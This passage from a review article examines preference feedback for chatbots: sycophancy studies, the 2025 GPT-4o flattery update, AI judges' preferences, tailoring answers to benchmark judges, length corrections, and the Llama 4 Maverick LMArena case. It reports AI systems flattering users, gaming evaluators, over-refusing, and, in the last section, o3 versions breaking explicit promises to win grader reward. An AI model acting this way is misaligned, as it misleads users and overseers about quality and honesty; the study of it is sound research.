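| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right, which weakens the claim that people generally reward flattery. The worrying exception is Arena, where voters also favor agreement with invalid moral claims. Arena voters judge answers to their own queries, and someone who asks whether they were right to snub a friend has a stake in the answer. Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, shows a slight preference against such agreement.

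### What users like and what helps them

Experiments with live chatbots support the idea that people are easily won over when they are personally involved. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either readily took their side or didn't. People rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. On seven-point scales, they were also about one point more convinced that they were right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

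In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants each talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

Sycophancy doesn't always make a better impression. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that answers generally seemed warmest when they were supportive but balanced, and in most conditions seemed less warm when they became flattering. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personalities and had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of them. Making the model more sycophantic than its default didn't significantly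 improve its ratings for respect, trust or satisfaction.

Participants did find the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three versions. Yet when a simulated user pushed back on its answers to factual questions, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. User ratings would therefore not favor ever more flattery, but they would favor the default over a version that was much more accurate when challenged.

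On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It started withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

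Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The update changed several things at once, so the effect of user ratings can't be isolated. The case does show that the same kind of approval can distort training and then hide the problem in the test meant to catch it.

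### Choosing between human and AI feedback

A chatbot tuned to win Arena votes would tend to refuse less and, on some moral questions, tell users what they want to hear. Replacing the voters with an AI judge would reduce the penalty for refusing, but the judge wouldn't be neutral either. Pasch suggests that AI judges penalize ethical refusals less because their developers trained them to refuse on the same grounds. If so, training a model on an AI judge's verdicts also trains it to follow the refusal policy of the judge's developer.

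Feedback from AI judges can also train models to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." A small model trained to satisfy these instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results, so the experiment doesn't show that AI feedback usually produces sycophancy.

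Users have good reason to think many refusals are needless. In Pasch's figures for disclaimers, they barely mind a warning if an answer follows it. People in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested subjects, marked answers down by 14 points for declining to give an opinion. They also disliked one-sided opinions and preferred a neutral discussion, which is reasonable on abortion or religion. Refusing also doesn't always keep the content from the user. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimate that strict moderation by companies with closed models helps weaker open models compete for risky requests.

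One argument for the AI judges is that a voter's satisfaction doesn't reflect how an answer affects other people. A user may be delighted to get working instructions for a scam, or to be told they don't need to apologize after a quarrel, but the scam's victim and the other person in the quarrel don't vote on the answer. In such cases, the AI judge's greater tolerance of refusals may be closer to what most people would endorse if they weren't the one asking.

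Developers can take labels from more than one source. The reward model for Claude 2 combined human judgments of helpfulness with AI judgments of harmlessness. This avoids asking Arena-style voters to judge whether their own requests are harmful, but someone still has to write the rules that the AI judge applies. Movva and colleagues' relabeling similarly worked because they had decided beforehand that refusing was the right answer in those pairs, which they could not have learned by counting votes.

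## How alike are AI judges, and can their preferences be used to raise benchmark scores?

A developer's choice of AI judge matters more if judges have different preferences. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* found that judges released by different companies in late 2025 treat refusals differently. Li and colleagues compared judges more broadly, using the weights they had fitted to each of their 32 models.

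For each scenario, they took the 29 weights of one judge and the 29 weights of another and computed the Pearson correlation r. It runs from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for the same pattern. The similarity of two judges is the average over all n scenarios:

similarity = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

This measure ignores how strong the preferences are overall. If one judge's weights are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 and another's are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2, r is 1, although the second judge's preferences are twice as strong. A few large weights can also dominate the result, because the regression's prior keeps most weights near zero. Two judges that both penalize severe errors heavily will look fairly similar even if their preferences on humor are opposed.

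### Size, family and fine-tuning

The human voters and GPT-4-Turbo both had clearly different preferences from most of the models, and both were closest to Alibaba's Qwen-72B and its chat version. Among the open models, how alike two models' preferences were seemed to depend on their size rather than their family.

| Pairs of open models | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Both under 14 billion parameters | 0.83 |
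| Both over 30 billion parameters | 0.88 |
| One from each size group | 0.74 |
| Same family | 0.81 |
| Different families | 0.81 |

Noise probably doesn't explain the size effect, even though small models are noisier judges and noise in the weights lowers correlations. If small and large models had the same underlying preferences and differed only in noise, the similarity between the two groups should be about 0.85, the geometric mean of the similarities within each group (0.83 and 0.88). It is 0.74.

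The comparison of families is weaker. Li and colleagues grouped models by series name, so Vicuna, WizardLM and Tulu 2 count as three families even though all three are based on Meta's LLaMA-2. Many same-family pairs also combine a small model with a large one, which lowers the same-family average if size affects similarity. But regrouping might not change much, because the LLaMA-2 models are about as similar to the three series built on them (0.74 to 0.77 on average) as to the four unrelated series (0.73 to 0.78).

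Li and colleagues also compared each pretrained model with its fine-tuned versions, which keeps size and base model constant. The average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.96 for nine of the ten pretrained models. The exception was LLaMA-2-7B, at 0.52, whose choices the regression predicted least accurately.

Fine-tuning made the models more decisive. The average gap between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B" grew for all ten. For LLaMA-2-70B, it rose from 0.68, which makes one letter about twice as likely as the other, to 4.06, which makes it about 58 times as likely. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes how strongly a model expresses its preferences, but not what those preferences are.

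That fits the numbers, but "strongly" could be misleading. Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer questions in the requested format, so it may give one letter a higher probability without having a stronger preference between the answers. The result also applies only to how models judge answers. A chat model may refuse many requests that its pretrained version would answer, yet still pick the same winner when it compares two answers.

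### Values inherited from the base model

If fine-tuning leaves preferences mostly unchanged, they must come largely from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, reached a similar conclusion about reward models, which developers usually make by fine-tuning a language model. But they found that the family of the base model matters.

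They had ten leading reward models score every token (a word or part of a word) in their vocabularies as an answer to each of 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with reward models built on Google's Gemma, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The researchers found the same split in the log-probabilities of the underlying language models, including the versions that had only been pretrained.

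They then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early on but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset to mitigate the difference, and even that didn't close the gap between reward models based on Qwen and those based on Llama and Gemma. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method may have helped preserve it.

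Li and colleagues' 29 properties mostly describe the quality and style of whole answers, and none of them distinguishes an answer that praises freedom from one that praises love. Two judges could therefore give these properties identical weights and still differ in the way Christian and colleagues describe. Li and colleagues also found that larger models were slightly more alike than smaller ones, while in Christian and colleagues' study the freedom–love gap between Llama and Gemma generally widened as the models got bigger.

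Li and colleagues' own figures also suggest that the base model matters for quality and style. In at least eight of the ten cases, a pretrained model was more similar to its fine-tuned versions than models in its size group were to each other on average. Sharing a base model therefore seems to make judges more alike than being similar in size does, even though the comparison of families shows no effect.

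Judges with different preferences may still rank chatbots in the same order. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. All three ranked the models in the same order, with GPT-4-Turbo first, so neither Claude nor Mistral put itself at the top. However, the models were fairly far apart in ability, and small biases matter more when models are close.

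### Tailoring answers to a judge

A developer who knows what a judge likes could train or instruct a chatbot to provide it. Li and colleagues tried this on two benchmarks, using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo as judges. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 queries, and a model's score is the percentage of its answers that the judge prefers to GPT-4-Turbo's. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, of which the researchers used only the first turns, and the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10.

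The first experiment used system messages, which are standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's query, to tell four models to display either the judge's three favorite properties for that type of query or its three least favorite. Each cell below gives the change in AlpacaEval 2.0 score, in percentage points, compared with no system message, first for the favorite properties and then for the least favorite.

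| Model writing the answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | +12.88 / −3.20 | −0.57 / −5.10 | +3.75 / −2.50 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | +14.47 / −2.02 | +0.71 / −0.42 | 0.00 / −5.00 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +28.83 / −0.69 | +2.76 / −3.12 | +1.25 / −20.00 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | +31.94 / +2.04 | +0.76 / −27.92 | 0.00 / −15.00 |

The 31.94-point change reported in the paper's abstract is the largest gain with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge. With GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, naming its favorite properties changed scores by between −0.57 and +2.76 points, while naming its least favorite properties lowered them by up to 27.92 points.

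One likely reason is that GPT-4-Turbo's favorite properties are hard to produce on request. Telling a model to avoid severe errors, for example, doesn't give it the knowledge to do so. The judge's least favorite properties include slang, attempts to persuade and admissions of limits, which any model can easily add.

The human test is much smaller, with 80 queries, so each query is worth 1.25 points and the largest gain, 3.75 points, amounts to three queries. Two of the paper's authors were the judges and knew what the experiment was meant to show. The falls of 15 and 20 points are too large to dismiss as chance, but the gains are not good evidence that tailoring works on people.

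On MT-Bench, naming favorite properties raised scores by 0.08 to 0.37, and naming least favorite properties lowered them by 0.04 to 0.59. The abstract's figure of 0.59 for MT-Bench is therefore a decrease, and it applies only to the experiment with system messages.

### Training on the fitted preferences

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues used DPO to train two small models, Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-13B. They relabeled their Arena pairs with the regression fitted to each judge, so the labels reflected only the 29 properties. They dropped pairs where the predicted chance of winning was between 35% and 65%, which left about 4,000 pairs per judge. To train a model against the judge's preferences, they swapped the winner and loser in every pair.

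Training toward the preferences raised MT-Bench scores by 0.03 to 0.74, and training against them lowered scores by 0.90 to 1.02. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the gain was larger with the weaker judge, as it was with the system messages. Alpaca-7B's score rose from 6.52% to 17.34% with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, but only from 3.08% to 4.10% with GPT-4-Turbo.

Across both experiments and both AI judges, 46 of the 48 changes went in the predicted direction. This is good evidence that the fitted weights capture real preferences, particularly because the benchmarks used different prompts from the one Li and colleagues used to collect preferences. In MT-Bench, the judge also rates answers one at a time instead of comparing them.

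### Do higher scores show manipulation?

Li and colleagues conclude that developers can manipulate these benchmarks. But a chatbot that makes fewer errors and follows the user's constraints more closely deserves a higher score, so evidence of manipulation has to show that the score rose more than the quality of the answers did. Wen and colleagues could show this because they checked correctness separately from the evaluators' approval, while Li and colleagues had no such independent measure.

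The drops in win rate have the same problem. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was instructed to show the properties that human judges like least, its win rate with them fell from 23.75% to 3.75%, but the judges may simply have noticed that the answers were worse. For example, human voters dislike it when a chatbot admits limits, and a chatbot instructed to do so may stop giving useful answers.

A better experiment would include, as a control, system messages that name three randomly chosen properties. If those messages also raised scores by 20 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the gains would have little to do with the judge's particular preferences. The table contains one hint of this, since GPT-4-Turbo's score with that judge rose by 2.04 points even when the message named the judge's least preferred properties.

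Dubois and colleagues also gave GPT-4-Turbo extra instructions on AlpacaEval and used a judge based on GPT-4-Turbo. When they added the generic instruction "Answer with as much detail as possible", the model's score rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. That gain of 14.3 points is far larger than the 0.76 points that Li and colleagues got by naming the judge's favorite properties, which they chose using the fitted weights.

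When Dubois and colleagues asked for concise answers instead, the score fell to 22.9%. Li and colleagues' message with the least favorite properties lowered the same model's score to almost the same level, 22.08%. That message may have lowered the score mainly by making the answers shorter.

These results fit poorly with the regression, in which length was not among GPT-4-Turbo's top three properties in any scenario. Rich information was in the top three for several scenarios, and a request for detail produces more information as well as more words. The regression's estimate for rich information may include some of the effect of length, or the judge may have responded differently to AlpacaEval's prompt. Either way, a judge's top three properties don't reliably show the easiest way to raise a score.

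### Correcting for length and style

Dubois and colleagues proposed a correction that estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = σ(model term + length term + query term)

The model term reflects the general difference in quality between the two models, and the query term reflects how hard each query is for them. The length term grows with the difference in length but levels off, because an extra hundred words matter less when an answer is already much longer. After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

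With this correction, GPT-4-Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was asked for concise or detailed answers, compared with 22.9% to 64.3% without it. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places in the ranking. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for the improvement was borderline (p = 0.07).

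The correction created a new way to cheat. A developer can cut most answers to a few characters but keep the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. In a test, this trick raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large length effects, which reduced the inflated score to 12.2%, still above the original 3.7%.

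LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a similar correction for human votes in Chatbot Arena. The correction adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers by their total. A 20-token gap therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60), but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020). LMSYS then normalized these values to compare the features' effects.

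Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may also be better, for example when an answer to a reasoning question explains its steps. In that case, the correction can remove credit that a model deserves.

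Correcting a score for a few visible features also doesn't guarantee that it measures substance. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between AI judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

The clearest public case of a developer tailoring a model to a preference benchmark involved human voters. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called, but the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version ranked second on the site, or fifth with style control. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

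LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customized this version for human preference. In the same statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena promised to update its policies to prevent similar confusion. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

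The drop from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates the difference between the two versions, because many models on the site had nearly equal scores. The versions may also have differed in more than style. Still, the case suggests that training a model for human preference can do much more for its ranking than Li and colleagues' system messages did in their small human test. Style control moved the experimental version down only three places, so it probably missed much of what voters liked. For example, the original style control didn't count emojis. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds them, along with the emotional tone of the answers.

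### Models that aim for the grader's approval

Training can also lead a model to do what it believes its grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and fine-tuned them on invented documents about what the grader and the company's leaders wanted. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task. When they said it rewarded honesty, the rate was 9%. The corresponding rates for an early version were 40% and 24%.
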